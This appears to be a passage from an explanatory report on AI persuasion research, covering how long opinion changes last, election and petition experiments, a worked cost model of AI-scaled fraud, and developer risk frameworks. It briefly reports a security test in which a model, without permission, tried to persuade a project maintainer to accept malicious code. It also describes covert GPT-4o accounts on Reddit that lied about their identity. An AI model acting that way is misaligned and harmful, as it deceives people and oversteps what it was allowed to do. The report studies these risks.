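At follow-up, the AI was still more persuasive than the humans, but it kept only 14% of its original effect. The humans kept 5%, though that figure is very uncertain. If their true effect was at the top of the interval, they kept about a quarter, so the results do not show that changes of opinion last longer when an AI causes them than when a person does. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but people who had talked to the AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

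The effect on donations did not last either. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

The effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the levers study, according to Faisal, between 36% and 42% of the change in attitudes remained after a month. In the expert study, 14% remained after ten months, whereas almost nothing would have been left if the effect had kept shrinking at the rate seen in the levers study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

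Timing therefore matters a great deal in an election. A voter who changes their mind in January may have changed it back by November. A campaign could hold its conversations in the final week, but its opponents could do the same, and they would all be competing for voters' attention. A campaign could also talk to the same voters repeatedly, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations with a model would add up, and the eight-week field experiment gives little reason to expect that they would.

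The decay of persuasion hardly matters when a fraud involves only one payment. The victim has to believe the story only until the money leaves the account, and doubting it the next morning will not recover a cryptocurrency transfer. In a romance-baiting scam the victim has to keep believing for weeks, but the scammer writes every day and can renew the belief. A bank that delays a large transfer gives the customer time to have doubts or call a relative. It is hard to tell from the persuasion experiments how much a day's delay would help, because they measured opinions within minutes or after weeks.

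### From opinions to actions

The best-known evidence on voters comes from experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025. Before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland, researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the leading candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes, the model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Simon notes that the conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do.

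The largest shift came in a smaller experiment, in which 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American. One likely reason is that people had firmer opinions about Harris and Trump than about psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. The models were less persuasive when they did not use evidence. Those that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

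These experiments measured what people said about candidates, not how they voted. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 5 to 9 out of 100 will still vote for Trump.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at AISI, measured an action directly in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had frontier models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and pig welfare, without revealing that persuasion was the aim. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

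In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 people in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points, from about 21% to about 40%. Talking to the model also made people in the first experiment 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the petition's organisation instead of moving it to another charity. The effect was tiny on a more tedious task, in which people could raise money by clicking the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the persuasive model made 2.3 more clicks, and this difference was not significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

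Language models can get people to act, at least when the action takes a minute or two. The experiments that showed this did not compare the models with human persuaders. The increases in action were as large as those in many earlier studies of canvassers and direct messages, but some of those studies included people who had not agreed to listen.

More surprisingly, changes in opinion did not predict changes in behaviour. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, increases in support for a petition were barely correlated with the number of signatures (r = 0.05). The correlation was also weak across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment (r = 0.18).

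These correlations are too imprecise to show that the two effects are unrelated. The correlation of 0.05, based on 15 data points, has a confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55. The correlation of 0.18, based on eight data points, has a confidence interval from about −0.60 to 0.79. A fairly strong relationship could still produce these results.

The comparison of strategies is better evidence. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, as in earlier studies, but it raised signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned correlated closely with changes in opinion (r = 0.87 and 0.85) but not with signing.

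One explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who already had. Supporters do not need more facts about child poverty, but they may need prompting to fill in a form. Political scientists call the change in opinion persuasion and the increase in signing mobilisation.

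A model that moves attitudes by 13 points may not change behaviour by a similar amount, so most of the experiments are a poor guide to votes or purchases. This weakens the argument for large-scale harm. But studies that measure only opinions can also miss cases where a model gets people who already agree to act, which strengthens the argument. Fraud also depends mostly on action. A victim may need little convincing that a good investment is desirable, but the fraudster still has to get them to transfer the money. Signing a petition is much easier than sending away one's savings, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to higher-stakes decisions, such as vaccination.

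### What an attempt costs

A fraudster's expected gain from one attempt is

G = p × L − c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, L is the amount the fraudster gains from a success, and c is the cost of making the attempt. The attempt is worth making when p × L is greater than c.

Suppose a gang has ten workers who can each approach 20 people a week. One person in a hundred pays, the average payment is $1,000, and each attempt costs $8 in wages and other expenses. The gang then replaces the workers with a model that costs $0.50 per attempt. All of these numbers are invented.

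| | Human workers | Model, equally persuasive | Model, half as persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per week | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Cost per attempt | $8 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Expected gain per attempt | $2 | $9.50 | $4.50 |
| Victims per week | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Expected gain per week | $400 | $95,000 | $45,000 |

The model that is as persuasive as a human creates 50 times as many victims, and one that is half as persuasive creates 25 times as many. If a shortage of labour kept the fraud small, a model can enlarge it without being more persuasive than a human.

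Cheaper attempts would also give gangs a reason to keep talking to people they now drop for seeming poor. At a 1% success rate, a gang using human workers needs an average payment of more than $800 per victim to make a profit, but a gang using the model needs only $50.

The example depends on the gang finding 10,000 people a week. If it has contact details for only 200, the model raises the weekly gain to $1,900 by saving on wages, but there are still two victims. A real gang may be limited by things other than labour, such as accounts that platforms have not blocked, ways to launder the money, and skilled staff for the final stage if a model cannot do it. People may also grow wary as they receive more attempts, which would lower p. In the example, though, p would have to fall from 1% to 0.05% before the model stopped making money.

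Language models are not always cheaper than people. Scam insiders said in interviews in 2024 and 2025 that forced labour still cost less than automation. That could change quickly if the price of automation falls, and it never applied to fraudsters who don't use forced labour.

Automation seems to save less in politics than in the invented example, where it cut costs sixteenfold. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching them, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, a saving of about a quarter to a half. A model makes the conversation itself almost free, but a campaign still has to pay to find people and get them to listen. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Chen and colleagues also found that traditional methods currently scale better.

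### The dispute over missing effects

If language models are very persuasive, their effects should be visible outside experiments. Tadepalli looked for such effects in politics and on social media and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90% of this spending but lost heavily, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI persuasion would have caused a late swing towards Republicans that polls partly missed, so the polls would have underestimated Republicans instead.

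This is good evidence that AI advertisements did not transform the election, but weak evidence about conversations. A campaign that uses AI to make a video still broadcasts a single message, and better models seem to add the least persuasive power in that format. With a four-point error, a small effect in the other direction could also go unnoticed. The texting bots reached too few people for their effect to show up in any poll. Even if one in ten of the voters who kept talking to them had changed their vote, a million texts would have gained the campaign only 170 to 340 votes.

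Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that had used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI could report only the operations it caught, and a more careful one might have escaped notice. But an operation that changed the opinions of millions would be hard to hide.

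The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Tadepalli accepts that models win arguments in experiments, and attributes the missing real-world effects to their inability to make anyone listen. Simon similarly argues that persuading people is the easy part, while getting their attention is hard and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. The last point fits the small shift among Trump supporters better than it fits the expert study, in which almost half of the AI's opponents ended up agreeing with it. People probably hold their opinions on museum artefacts less firmly than their party loyalties.

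One test outside the laboratory suggests that models persuade people who are willing to listen. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The accounts changed minds about as often as the top 2% of human users. OpenAI had earlier asked contractors to rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, and the model ranked only around the 78th percentile.

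The Zurich accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The experiment caused a backlash because nobody on the forum had consented to it, but Linch argues that the deception made it more realistic, since harmful persuasion will also be dishonest. The forum's users had asked for arguments, so the experiment does not show whether people would pay attention to arguments they had not asked for.

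Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, now places models between professional and peak human ability in the laboratory, but still rates them lower outside it. One reason is that people in jobs that rely on persuasion have adopted language models at a normal rate for office workers, and much more slowly than programmers have. If models were better than salespeople, companies would presumably adopt them faster. Legal and reputational constraints may be slowing some companies, but scammers face neither, and some already use ChatGPT routinely.

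Linch is worried anyway, because future models may become better than any human at broader skills such as building relationships and movements. The lack of visible effects in 2026 is only weak evidence against that possibility.

Elections may also be the wrong place to look for early harm. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. It also describes a security test in which a model, without permission, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In both cases the persuader needed to convince only one or a few people, whose jobs included reading messages from strangers. AISI adds that such examples do not show how effective this kind of influence is.

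### How developers treat persuasion

AI companies publish frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In late 2025, the leading developers disagreed about whether these capabilities should include persuasion.

OpenAI's first risk framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and chose to deal with it through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches that threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged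 the risk from highly persuasive models but set no threshold because it considered the capability too poorly understood for firm commitments.

European rules reduce these differences somewhat. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, if they sign its safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed.

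The frameworks focus on catastrophes, so they are poorly suited to ordinary fraud. A thousand separate scams that each take $5,000 from a retired person might never count as severe harm from one model. Preventing these scams depends more on whether the model refuses to help, whether the company notices the scammer's account, and whether a bank stops the payment.
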